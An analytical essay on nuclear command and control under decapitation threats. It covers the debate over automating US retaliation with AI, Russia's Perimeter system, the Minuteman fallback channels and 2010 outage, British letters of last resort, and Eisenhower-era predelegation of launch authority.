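A president needs to retaliate within six minutes only if the country could not retaliate later. In *Whither Skynet?*, the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien (2019) argued that Russia's new weapons had not created that problem for the United States. The Avangard glider is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower over a long flight, so it gives leaders more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo could threaten ports, but it could not reach the Nebraska headquarters of US Strategic Command, which directs all American nuclear forces, and would struggle to get near Washington. O'Brien took more seriously the cruise missiles that submarines near the coast could fire at the capital with little warning. But that threat had existed for decades, and the government had responded by spreading its leaders among fixed and mobile posts.

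His most important point concerns ballistic missile submarines, some of which are always at sea. A surprise attack on Washington would not destroy them, and Ashton Carter had already noted that they need neither quick orders nor reliable warning to do their job. Minuteman crews may have less than half an hour before incoming warheads reach their silos, so a short interruption in communications can prevent them from firing. Submarine crews can wait, so an enemy would have to prevent every surviving successor from contacting any of them for as long as they remained at sea, and be confident of doing so before starting a nuclear war.

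However, submarines protect the weapons better than they protect the link that carries orders. Seawater blocks most radio waves, and an enemy could easily destroy the large transmitters on land that normally reach submerged crews. The navy therefore relies on relay aircraft that trail antennas several miles long, and a submarine must keep its receiving antenna within a few meters of the surface. Carter saw no fundamental reason why a mix of such links should be less reliable after an attack than the links to land-based missiles. O'Brien suggested that the United States could also give submarine captains a "letter of last resort", sealed instructions for use if the government is gone. The letter would cover the case where no order can arrive, but it would give the captain authority in advance, which carries risks.

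O'Brien also doubted that a machine could judge an attack correctly. Both players of Go can see every stone on the board, but in a nuclear crisis an enemy would be planting false data and destroying the sensors and links that supply real data. A system that reacted to every loss of data would be dangerous, and one that tolerated such losses might be no better than the people it replaced. He preferred to give a president more hours to decide, using mobile command posts, duplicate links and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air.

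In his 1985 book, Blair recommended repairs that would make prompt retaliation possible, but his long-term goal was to delay any retaliatory strike by at least 24 hours. Lowther and McGiffin wanted to fit the decision into the few minutes available, while Blair wanted a command network that would still work the next day. If such a network is feasible, it removes most of the need for automation and, unlike automation, reduces the danger of a false alarm.

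Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, replied that critics had attacked a straw man. He said the original article's title was meant to provoke and that AI was only one of four options. But he stood by the claim that the command network might fail before a president could respond, and rejected the view that Russia's new weapons posed no substantial threat to it. He also thought it unfair to demand perfection from AI when people make mistakes under stress, and expected the technology to improve quickly. It has improved quickly, which weakens objections based on what computers could do in 2019. But even a very capable system cannot recover information that its sensors never collected, and it would still act on whatever data an attacker let through.

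*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, by the same writers, returned to the subject in War on the Rocks in March 2024. It did not persuade the military leadership. According to TechSpot, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said later that year that AI would improve nuclear command and control but "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us".

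The reply about submarines works for the United States because it has a large fleet and many ways to communicate with its submarines. A state that keeps a few missiles on land and controls them from one or two bunkers has no comparable protection, and a rival with accurate conventional weapons might be able to cut those missiles off from command without using a nuclear weapon.

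## The Soviet Perimeter system: silence as one condition among several

Soviet planners also feared decapitation, and by the mid-1980s they had a response between launching whenever contact was lost and waiting forever for an order. Officers in a protected bunker could order retaliation themselves, but only if contact was lost, permission had been given in advance, and nuclear explosions had been confirmed.

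This arrangement is usually called Perimeter, but *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) explains that Perimeter is strictly only one of several channels for delivering a launch order, and that the rules for sending the order belong to the wider command system. The distinction matters in the dispute over how automatic Perimeter was, because a machine can deliver an order that a person decided to send.

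### Waiting for the explosions

In the late 1960s, rival Soviet missile design bureaus fought over nuclear strategy, a dispute insiders called the "small civil war". A government commission settled it by recommending that the country absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever weapons survived. According to Podvig, the designers of the command system wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

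Geography was another reason to wait. The Soviet Union had no equivalent of the American radars in Greenland and Alaska, so its leaders could expect only a few minutes between the time a radar detected incoming missiles and the first explosions. Satellites could later provide an independent check on the radars but added little warning time.

Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission since the 1960s, explained in handwritten notes, which Podvig later published, the rule that leaders had to wait for nuclear explosions before launching. Leaders would use the minutes between warning and impact to decide what to do and prepare their forces, but only an explosion could confirm an attack for certain. The same rule applied to a faster option, developed in the early 1980s, in which missiles would take off while enemy warheads were still landing. Engineers hardened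 the missiles to fly through nuclear clouds, which Khromov said cost as much as building the hardened silos.

Khromov was correcting a book that Podvig had edited. Its chapter *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2001) described the main option in Soviet doctrine as launch on warning, which means launching before any warhead lands. Podvig now accepts Khromov's version and recalls nothing in the Soviet documents he has seen that contradicts it. The spending on hardened missiles also supports Khromov, since a country that expected to launch before the first explosion would have had less use for them.

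### From the preliminary command to the rockets

In peacetime, Soviet missiles could not physically carry out a launch order. The leaders first had to send a preliminary command, which connected the network that would carry the order and authorized at least one reserve command post to issue it under certain conditions. According to Podvig, after an alarm the duty officer at the General Staff, the military high command, would set up a conference call. The country's leader, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff would probably take part and send the command from portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases". Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that permission to use nuclear weapons requires a code from at least two of the three terminals. Podvig cautions that outsiders have no reliable information about who must join the call.

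The reserve post then needed evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Beudot's essay *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, which draws on the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, lists seismic, light and pressure data. Requiring several effects at once screens out many natural causes, such as earthquakes, which shake the ground without producing a flash.

The post also had to establish that it had lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff's central command post. Thompson (2009), who interviewed the retired Soviet command-and-control officer Valery Yarynich for *Wired* magazine, describes a waiting period of perhaps 15 minutes to an hour. If a link to the General Staff still worked and no further signs of attack appeared during the wait, the system would shut down, since somebody was presumably alive to give orders. If the link had failed, authority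 would pass to whoever was on duty in the bunker. According to Beudot, three officers were stationed there. The 2001 chapter says that once all the conditions were met, a command post could order a launch with its own authorizing codes.

Command rockets, which carry radio transmitters in place of warheads, would then fly over the missile fields and repeat the order for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in surviving silos could launch without any action by their crews, who might be dead. In an ordinary launch, many crews handle the order, and any of them might hesitate. Perimeter bypasses those crews, so the few people in the bunker are the last who could doubt the evidence.

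*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test of the command rockets on 13 November 1984. The General Staff activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka. The test showed that a rocket could deliver a launch order to a missile and that the missile would then fire itself. It showed less about who would decide to launch in a war, because the General Staff had started the test.

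### How much of it was automatic

Blair's article introduced the system to the American public as a doomsday machine. He wrote that the General Staff would send a "fail deadly" message containing part of the unlock codes, after which the radio station could act alone. Its equipment would register explosions and the loss of contact, form a launch order and transmit it. A small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", but the other steps were automated.

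In a New York Times report carried by the Roanoke Times (1993), some American intelligence officials said the available evidence did not support Blair's account. Stephen Meyer, an expert on the Russian military at MIT, found the account "quite credible". Robert Gates, who had recently led the CIA, said his first instinct was that the Russians "wouldn't do that", but added that they had surprised the agency before.

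According to Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, Yarynich had been Blair's source and later corrected his account. Yarynich agreed that part of the system worked without people, but insisted that people in a protected command post made the final decision. Thompson, Hoffman and Podvig all describe a person in that role, while Blair (2014) still wrote of an apparatus "that automated retaliation". Blair had also put a team at the radio station, so the two versions differ over whether the team would judge the evidence or just follow a procedure.

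The best documentary evidence that Perimeter was not fully automatic is a memorandum by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party department responsible for the defense industry. Belyakov complained that officials were paying too little attention to a proposal for fully automatic retaliation, in which the leaders would have switched the system to automatic mode when war seemed close and told the enemy that they had done so. He would have had no reason to complain if the proposal had already been in force, so the system was probably not automatic when he wrote the memorandum.

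The 2001 chapter describes an even more automatic, default-to-launch plan, which Soviet officials rejected. Leaders could have activated Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would have launched by themselves if no order to stop arrived within a set time. A broken link could therefore have started a nuclear war by blocking that order. The planners saw this danger, and by all indications they never deployed Perimeter in this form.

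Much of the rest is inference. According to the chapter's notes, there was "almost no information" about Russian command and control, and the chapter's description drew on a few published works, chiefly by Blair and Yarynich. Thompson interviewed Yarynich and Podvig cites his book, so several accounts that seem to confirm one another depend partly on Yarynich. Belyakov's memorandum and Khromov's notes are separate evidence that the system had no automatic mode and that it waited for explosions. No published document contains the bunker officers' instructions, and Podvig says nobody outside knows how much freedom they had to refuse.

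### Yarynich's claim that it bought time

Yarynich was proud of Perimeter and thought it made a hasty war less likely because leaders who trust a backup system can wait, a reason Barrett also attributes to Blair. If radars reported incoming missiles, the leaders could send the preliminary command and do nothing more. If the radars had actually detected a flock of geese, nothing would explode and the alert could end.

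*Or, How I Learned To Stop Worrying* (2009), a blog post that reproduces part of Thompson's article, quotes a statement that the system was meant "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". Keeping the system secret from the enemy weakened it as a deterrent, but it could still restrain Soviet leaders, who knew about it.

Yarynich's claim is plausible, but Perimeter may deserve only part of the credit. The Soviet Union had chosen to retaliate after absorbing an attack more than a decade before Perimeter entered service in January 1985. Podvig argues that Soviet leaders felt little pressure to use their missiles before losing them, because a small surviving part of the force would be enough. Perimeter also could not have calmed anyone during the false alarm of September 1983, which happened before the system entered service. Yarynich's argument therefore rests on how Perimeter would work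 in a crisis, because there is no known crisis in which it had this effect.

Thompson asked Yarynich what would happen if a computer virus, an earthquake, a reactor meltdown and a power cut together convinced the system that a war had begun. Yarynich dismissed the concern because a person would still have to act. But Barrett has objected that an officer sealed in the bunker would have few grounds to refuse.

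### What an attacker could fake or prevent

According to the published accounts, the reserve post would respond to a loss of contact in these ways:

| | No nuclear explosion confirmed | Nuclear explosions confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaders have not sent the preliminary command** | The post holds | The post holds unless surviving leaders send the command |
| **Leaders have sent it** | The post holds and keeps watching | The duty officers can order a launch |

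Lost contact is the easiest condition for an attacker to produce when trying to cause a mistaken launch. On 18 August 1991, colleagues plotting to remove Mikhail Gorbachev cut the communications at his holiday home in Crimea. At 16:32, the officers responsible for his nuclear terminal lost every line except a radio telephone to a nearby government exchange. When they asked the exchange what was wrong, they were told it was "a breakdown". Gorbachev was still alive, but a weapon that fired whenever it lost contact with the president might have responded as if he had been killed. Perimeter's published conditions also required nuclear explosions and the loss of the General Staff, neither of which had occurred.

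An attacker who could also fake the explosions would still need the leaders to have sent the preliminary command. Let *a* be the chance that they have sent it when no attack is under way, *c* the chance that the post then receives false evidence of both explosions and lost contact, and *h* the chance that the officers act on that evidence. The chance of a mistaken launch is *a* × *c* × *h*. If each were one in a hundred, that chance would be one in a million. Without interfering with the post, an attacker who could frighten the leaders into sending the command would raise *a* to one and make a mistaken launch a hundred times more likely.

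The leaders might not need much persuading to send the preliminary command. It does not launch anything, so Podvig thinks the threshold for sending it is "not prohibitively high". This lets leaders wait calmly, but it also makes it easier for them to remove the first safeguard. They would probably do so in a crisis, when jamming, sabotage or conventional bombing might already be cutting their links.

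Podvig therefore considers automation more dangerous at this early stage than in the bunker. If the officers' job is to order a launch when a red light comes on, he asks, does it matter whether they trigger it or the signal does? People assessing the first warning may have more information and more chance to question it, but Ryabikhin describes a warning system that gives them little chance to do so. Its designers removed a channel that would have let operators judge the missile situation visually, arguing that experts had written and tested the software, while operators had less training and could be emotional. The system raises the threat level automatically, and an operator can only report separately that the warning looks wrong.

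People have caught at least one error at this stage. Yarynich wrote in his book that the missile forces' command center once sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognized the error. Khodorkovsky dates the incident to the 1970s, before Perimeter existed. Most units doubted the command, which is encouraging, but they received it in peacetime, when nothing else suggested a war.

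An attacker who wants to prevent retaliation could instead try to kill the leaders in a surprise attack before they send the preliminary command. The reserve post would then have no authority to act, however many explosions it detected, and Perimeter would hold fire like any other default-to-hold system until a surviving successor could send the command. If Ryabikhin is right about the terminals, killing or isolating two of the three people who carry them would block the command, at least until replacements took over. The two-terminal rule stops one unstable leader from starting a war, but it also means an attacker has to reach only two of the three people rather than all of them.

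Leaders can close this gap by sending the command early. According to the 2001 chapter, they could do so in a crisis once their forces were on high alert, even without a warning of incoming missiles. This would give them a better guarantee against decapitation, but throughout the crisis they would have to rely on the sensors and the bunker officers to prevent a mistaken launch.

Conventional weapons expose another gap. If accurate non-nuclear missiles killed the leaders and destroyed the General Staff's command post, the reserve post would lose contact but detect no nuclear explosion. Under the published rules it would hold fire, even if the leaders had sent the preliminary command. Ryabikhin reports that Russian officers already worry that such weapons could undermine their ability to retaliate. Dropping the requirement for a nuclear explosion would address that worry, but it would also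 remove the strongest protection against mistaking a broken link for the loss of the leaders.

### The system today

Russia has confirmed little beyond the system's existence. Ryabikhin notes that General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the missile forces, said in a 2011 newspaper interview that Perimeter was on combat duty. On 31 July 2025, during a quarrel with President Donald Trump, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the "Dead Hand" as a threat in a Telegram post but gave no technical details.

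In September 2026, Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used military procurement records to trace a large construction project at Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals that contains one of the reserve command posts. The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, published related stories. *Russia Has Modernized the Perimeter Retaliatory Nuclear Strike System* (Yesina, 2026), in the Russian government's newspaper, repeated the finding that large quantities of building materials had gone to the site between 2018 and 2024.

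The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) reports both the claim of reactivation and Podvig's objection that nobody had ever switched the system off. A poster found by the Dossier Center supports Podvig, because its chronology shows no shutdown. The poster dates the start of construction to 1982, after surveyors found that radio signals could pass unusually well through the mountain's rock. Podvig regards the recent work as a significant upgrade that has not changed the principles of Russian command.

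Two commentators on Russian state media, neither speaking for the government, agreed that the system had stayed in service. *Expert Kazakov* (Belkin, 2026) quoted Alexander Kazakov, a political philosopher, as saying that Perimeter had never been switched off and that Russia had modernized it. *Expert Khodarenok Explains the Purpose of Russia's Perimeter System* (Tyulyubaeva, 2026) reported that Mikhail Khodarenok, a colonel and military analyst, told the same outlet that Perimeter would act when there was no contact with the leadership and the enemy had already carried out nuclear strikes on Russia. His description matches two of the conditions in the older accounts but omits the preliminary command.

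The most important claim comes from Viktor Khalin, a retired general who helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. He wrote in a veterans' newspaper that Russia could now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of the Kremlin, explains that a person makes the final decision in automated mode, whereas in automatic mode the launch can proceed without a further human decision once the leaders have activated the system. Podvig replies that the automatic capability already existed in the 1980s, when the Soviet leadership chose not to use it. Khalin's article is evidence that the system can operate automatically, but not that Russia's leaders have chosen to use it that way.

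Russia may also have become more willing to act before any nuclear explosion. Since 2020, its published nuclear doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reliable data about a ballistic missile launch, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects the wording may be meant mainly to make attackers less certain, because the geography that persuaded Soviet planners to wait has not changed. But if Russian leaders did fire on warning alone, an adversary could trigger a launch by faking a convincing attack, without a nuclear explosion or a loss of contact.

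## Passing launch authority to others when the link is cut

Under Perimeter, a loss of contact was one reason to move the decision from the Kremlin to a bunker. American and British planners also wanted their forces to be able to act after a link broke, without letting the break itself start a war. In their systems, someone else may take over if a weapon's normal commanders can't be reached, but a person still has to order the launch. How much authority passes to that person varies. An aircraft can relay a launch order to an American missile that has lost contact with its crew, but the president still has to decide. A British submarine captain who can't reach the government may open a letter in which the prime minister has either made the decision or left it to the captain. Under President Dwight Eisenhower, several American commanders could make the decision themselves.

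### The Minuteman timer

American land-based missiles sit in unmanned silos, monitored by crews in underground control centers. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* quotes an Air Force Magazine report that the crews must answer a prompt every six hours by sending their missiles what amounts to a stand-down order. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the missiles start checking for a launch command from one of the military's command aircraft.

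The crew's answer is a keep-alive signal. When the timer runs out, it only opens a second channel for orders, so this system is not the American dead hand that some readers of the original report took it to be. Robert Hopkins, a retired air force pilot and historian quoted by The War Zone, explained that any other control center can answer in place of the missing crew and that a missed prompt leads to further inquiries.

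Colonel Eric Felt, who ran an air force missile office, described a similar switch in AFCEA's *Modernizing the Airborne Nuclear Launch System*. If a silo loses communication with a control center, its radio starts listening for the Airborne Launch Control System, equipment carried on the navy's E-6B Mercury aircraft. People aboard receive an order from the command authorities, check that it is genuine and transmit launch commands to the silos. Each silo has a buried antenna that should survive a nearby explosion.

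Felt argues that with the system in place, an enemy would have to destroy 450 silos to paralyze the whole force, rather than just 45 control centers. This is true only if an aircraft gets off the ground and can reach someone entitled to give the order. The continuous Looking Glass flights ended in 1990, and Hopkins says that no command post is routinely in the air now. An attacker could therefore try to destroy the control centers and the parked aircraft, which is harder than destroying the centers alone but much easier than hitting every silo.

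The timer is also slow. If a crew died a minute after answering a prompt, the next prompt would not come for almost six hours, while a missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive. The loss of communication that Felt describes could open the airborne channel sooner than the timer would.

From 1963 to 1991 the air force could also reach silos whose crews were dead. According to The War Zone, it could launch a rocket carrying a radio repeater, which would broadcast the launch order as it passed over the missile fields. Perimeter's command rockets do the same job, but Perimeter also has a bunker whose officers can give the order themselves, which the American rocket system lacked.

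An attacker cannot make a Minuteman missile fire by cutting its command link. Losing the link does change which orders the missile will accept, and an accident in October 2010 showed the practical effect.

### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, all five control centers of a missile squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with their 50 missiles. That was a third of the 150 in the base's missile wing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuke Field Vigilance* (2012). The crews could see only that the missiles' status was "down". To make sure none had left its silo, security forces checked all 50 sites through television cameras, then spent several hours inspecting them in person. The outage lasted nearly 45 minutes, according to the official account in Cronk's *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (2010).

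Early reports blamed a power failure, which the air force denied. Its spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, said a control center "didn't wait to take its turn". The centers use a shared communication line one after another, and this one was transmitting in the wrong time slot. *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* (Borja, 2020) traces the fault to a circuit card that had not been seated properly in one center's computer. The five centers were supposed to back one another up, but this fault jammed the line for all of them, much as one relay station had cut off several telephone circuits in 1961.

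A loose card in the same type of computer had caused similar trouble for the air force in 1998, and investigators recommended changes to the way technicians installed the cards. According to the report on the 2010 outage, the air force had never carried out some of those recommendations, and doing so might have prevented or shortened the outage. In 2011 the air force spent more than $10 million on fixes, including hardware to hold the cards in place and to detect jamming of the line.

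Borja is more worried that the silos would have responded to a launch order sent by radio. In normal operation, the control centers continuously block the silos from acting on airborne launch commands, but during the outage they could not send the blocking signal. If someone had imitated such an order and broadcast it, the crews could not have stopped it. Blair's New York Times article on the outage, reprinted in Asharq Al-Awsat as *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*, raised the broader worry that the crews could not tell whether an enemy was trying to launch the missiles, which fire on receiving a short stream of computer code and are "indifferent about the code's source".

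Forging the order would have been very difficult. Borja notes that arming, targeting and launching a missile takes many separate codes, that the crews do not hold all of them, and that none of the weaknesses she lists would be enough for an attacker to launch one. The loose card removed one of two barriers to a forged order but left the stronger one, the codes, in place. An attacker who could forge the order but was normally blocked by the control centers would have good reason to cause a silence first.

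The air force replied in general terms that backup systems had protected the safety, security and command of the missiles throughout, and that nothing suggested a malicious cause. It did not discuss forged radio orders. An unnamed administration official quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) said that the president's ability to use the missiles had never decreased, since an aircraft could still have launched them. The same open channel that troubled Borja reassured the official. It helped ensure that the missiles could always be launched when ordered, but somewhat weakened the assurance that they would never be launched without authorization.

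President Barack Obama ordered a search for similar weaknesses. According to Blair's article, investigators found that the silos had internet connections through which hackers might have shut down the missiles' guidance systems, disabling them for days or weeks. The article also says that in the mid-1990s the Pentagon learned that outsiders might have been able to take control of a navy transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines. The navy responded by telling submarine crews not to accept any unexpected launch order they couldn't verify through a second source. This rule makes it much harder to forge an order but somewhat easier to block a genuine one, because an attacker now needs to cut off only one of the two sources.

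### Sealed letters on British submarines

Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on four submarines, at least one of which is always on patrol. The country is small enough for a heavy attack to kill the prime minister and everyone who might take over. In 1983, officials wrote a brief on this problem in case a new prime minister replaced Margaret Thatcher at that year's election. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024) quotes the brief, which has since been declassified.

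The brief described several layers of replacements. As tension rose, the prime minister would appoint two "nuclear deputies". One would stay in Whitehall, and the other would go to the navy's headquarters at Northwood, outside London, and take charge if Northwood lost contact with the prime minister and the first deputy. Groups of ministers and officials could also scatter around the country, each able to act as a small central government. The submarine captains would have to act alone only if an attack destroyed all of these.

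Their instructions had two stages. A captain was to open a sealed envelope if there were signs of a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval broadcasts had been silent for four hours. This envelope held instructions from the commander of the fleet, which set out when the captain could open a second envelope containing the prime minister's orders. An attacker who blocked every naval broadcast for four hours could therefore cause a captain to open the first envelope. The conditions for opening the second are still secret, so outsiders cannot judge how much further evidence the captain needed.

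The same brief gave a Royal Air Force commander much more freedom. If nuclear weapons had actually exploded in Britain and no political authority could be reached, the head of Strike Command could order retaliation on his own responsibility. The officials explained that they had made this exception because bombers could survive an attack only by taking off, and would then soon run out of fuel. Submarines could wait, so the commander of the fleet did not need the same power.

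Current procedures are probably similar in outline. John Gower, a retired rear admiral, was the senior defense ministry official responsible for British nuclear command policy until 2014. He writes in *United Kingdom* (2019) that a captain may open the prime minister's letter only after a long, multistep process. He also confirms that British missiles have no coded locks and each submarine sails with all the information it needs to launch. Britain therefore relies on its crews to prevent an unauthorized launch, although several officers would have to cooperate to carry one out.

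Gower argues that the letters deter an attack whatever orders they contain, because an enemy can never rule out that the prime minister has ordered retaliation. Naval Gazing's blog post *Letters of Last Resort* (2026) lists the four options that prime ministers are generally thought to have: retaliate, do not retaliate, join a surviving ally such as the United States or Australia, or let the captain decide. The government has not confirmed the list. According to tompashby's *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (2026), the Ministry of Defence said in July 2026 that it had no information on the options and suggested asking the Cabinet Office, which administers the letters.

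The captain may not carry out the orders either. In a response to Gower's article, Robert Forsyth, a former second in command of a Polaris submarine, wrote that he and a fellow officer had agreed not to fire unless they had positive signs that Britain was under attack. Gower called this insubordination and said it had left a gap in the country's defenses. Officers who insist on their own evidence are a good safeguard against mistaking silence for an attack, but a deterrent that depends on their consent is less certain than the government intended. An attacker could not have counted on the gap, however, because nobody else knew about the agreement.

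A four-hour silence is more alarming if such silences rarely happen by accident. Gower says that in more than 50 years of patrols the command network has never failed to deliver a test firing message when required. According to STV News' *John Major told UK's nuclear communications vulnerable*, the prime minister's private secretary called the system for reaching the submarines "inadequate and vulnerable" in a secret 1990 note. The secretary was arguing for an expensive replacement, and Gower had helped to run the network he described. If Gower is right, ordinary faults almost never silence every channel for hours, so a captain who hears nothing should suspect an attack or deliberate jamming. The captain cannot simply radio for instructions, because doing so would risk revealing the submarine's position to enemy submarines, according to Arms Control Wonk (2007).

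### The story about BBC radio

A captain who suspects that Britain has been destroyed is supposed to listen for *Today*, the morning news program on BBC Radio 4, and to open the prime minister's letter if several days pass without it. This is the best-known claim about the letters, but it is also one of the worst sourced.

The story appeared in the press in September 1996, when *World ends when you can't hear Naughtie* (Bevins, 1996) reported a passage from a new book by the historian Peter Hennessy. Hennessy wrote that tuning in to *Today* was the final check and that the number of days was highly secret, but he did not name his source.

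Hennessy had excellent contacts in the British government and saw many official papers, so he may well have heard this from someone who knew. But the 1983 brief mentions only naval broadcasts, and Gower's account does not mention the BBC. Later versions often present the program as one test among several. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* lists it alongside attempts to pick up transmissions from the navy and the defense ministry. Hackaday's *Radio Apocalypse* (2023) reports the view of a radio enthusiast, who has no special access to the orders, that the story is probably untrue. Most likely, crews could use the BBC as one sign of life among many, and people retelling the story turned it into the decisive test.

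The BBC unintentionally tested the story in June 2026. T3's *After 92 years, the BBC shuts down its most groundbreaking radio service* (2026) confirms that Radio 4 ended its long-wave broadcasts on 27 June. A distant submarine would have had the best chance of receiving long wave, which travels much farther than FM or digital radio. According to the BBC statement in WorldDAB's *Radio 4 broadcasts on Long Wave end on 27 June 2026* (2026), the BBC closed the service because few people still listened and the equipment was too old to be worth replacing. A submarine whose orders still relied on long wave would have lost Radio 4 for purely commercial reasons. Presumably the navy had either changed the orders or never depended on them.

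If the Radio 4 test did exist, it would have protected better against a faked silence than against faked broadcasts after a real attack. To make a captain think that Britain had been destroyed, an attacker would have had to silence a national broadcaster for days as well as the navy's own transmitters. An attacker who had destroyed Britain could have faked the broadcasts to keep the letters sealed, as a reader of Naval Gazing imagined Russia doing. Public broadcasts carry no authentication, so a captain could not have been sure that the voices were real. But a convincing imitation would have had to include several days of invented news about Britain.

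### Eisenhower's advance instructions

The British letter takes effect only after the government has gone, but Eisenhower authorized his commanders to use nuclear weapons while the government still existed if they could not reach the president in time. He first gave this authority in the mid-1950s, for nuclear weapons meant to shoot down bombers over American territory. On 22 May 1957 he authorized broader instructions, and officials then spent about two years arguing over the wording. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates his approval of the instructions to late 1959.

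*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how closely the president supervised the drafting. He wanted to make sure nobody assumed the authority to use nuclear weapons "through accident or misinformation", and thought extending it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven senior officers were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen them. These officers included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Their authority was supposed to end as soon as they could communicate with the president or a successor.

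Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* shows that the head of Strategic Air Command could order retaliation for an attack on the United States only if he could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, and a nuclear attack had "in fact occurred", as established by procedures the president approved. An attacker who only cut the telephone lines would have met just the first condition. Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also required the commander to warn bomber crews that they might be called back before reaching their targets, so even a mistaken order to the bombers could have been corrected for a few hours.

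The rules for forces overseas were looser. A major assault on American troops abroad could justify a nuclear response if there was no time to consult the president, and Burr points out that the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks. If Soviet tanks had overrun American forces in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war on his own authority. An attacker who cut the link to Washington would have excluded the president, the person most likely to refuse, from that decision.

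Daniel Ellsberg found that such a cut might not require an attacker. He studied nuclear command in the Pacific for the RAND Corporation around 1960 and described it in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). The American commander in Hawaii was understood to have authority to use nuclear weapons if he lost contact with Washington, and radio contact failed for part of almost every day. Ellsberg also reported that the commander had passed similar authority to some of his subordinates, who had communication gaps of their own. Eisenhower's secrecy and careful wording were meant to prevent such further delegation.

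If the Pacific instructions resembled those for Strategic Air Command, the commander still needed proof of a nuclear attack, as well as a lost link. But requiring a lost link gives little protection if the link is lost every day. Suppose it was down for two hours a day. A false report of an attack arriving at a random time would have had a one in twelve chance of arriving during an outage, when nobody in Washington could correct it. An attacker could have improved those odds by waiting for an outage before sending a false report.

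A commander's temperament also mattered. Feaver and Geers recount that General Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command until 1957, told a presidential commission that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. He was describing a first strike launched on his own judgment. Eisenhower trusted his senior commanders, but because only a few people had read the instructions, an officer who misunderstood them would have been hard to correct.

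The practice continued after Eisenhower, and Feaver and Geers write that up to seven commanders held such authority at times between his administration and Gerald Ford's. In October 1968, Lyndon Johnson's advisers reviewed a plan called Furtherance. If the president was dead or missing, the plan provided under certain circumstances for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, so a commander following it could have attacked a country that had done nothing. The advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of the two, and answering a conventional attack with conventional weapons. In 1976 the government reportedly planned to withdraw at least some of the authority granted in the 1950s. It is not publicly known whether any remains.

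Feaver and Geers give reasons why a government might still want to predelegate launch authority. Making communications survive every imaginable attack would be extremely expensive, if it is possible at all, while predelegation costs almost nothing. It is also quicker than finding the next person in the line of succession, who may know little about nuclear war. Deciding how much to disclose is harder. The arrangement can deter only an enemy who knows about it, but an enemy who knows its exact conditions can try to fake or avoid them. The public did not learn of the American instructions until the early 1980s, and the government did not release their text until 2001, with some passages still withheld. North Korea, by contrast, has published its delegation clause, and in 2026 Iran's foreign minister spoke openly of advance instructions.

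### What the substitute can find out

Delegation makes decapitation less attractive because someone else may still retaliate if the leaders are killed. As before, let *g* be the chance that a normal order gets through, and let *q* be the chance that the substitute retaliates if it does not. The attacker can then expect damage of [*g* + (1 − *g*) × *q*] × *R*. Suppose an attack on the command network cuts *g* to 0.1. Without delegation, the attacker can expect 10 percent of the damage that certain retaliation would do. If there is an even chance that the substitute will fire, the attacker can expect 55 percent.

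Delegation risks a mistaken launch when the silence is false. Let *m* be the chance that the substitute then fires. Delegating does less expected harm than holding fire only if (1 − *p*) × *q* × *U* is greater than *p* × *m* × *W*. A dead-man design sets both *q* and *m* to one, since it fires either way. A person helps only as far as he or she can tell a real attack from a false silence. If 99 silences in a hundred are false and the two harms are equal, the substitute must be more than 99 times as likely to fire after a real attack as after a false silence. This calculation leaves out the attacks that delegation deters, but the standard is still demanding for someone who has just lost contact with everyone who would normally know what was happening.

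The three arrangements differ greatly in what the substitute must judge and what information they have. The crew of an American command aircraft does not need to judge whether an attack is real, because it still waits for an authenticated order. A submarine captain has only what the radio picks up, but can listen for days. Eisenhower's commanders had radars, troops and staff officers, and could see an attack on their own forces better than Washington could. They knew less about whether the president was alive or was negotiating an end to the fighting, and might have had only minutes to decide.

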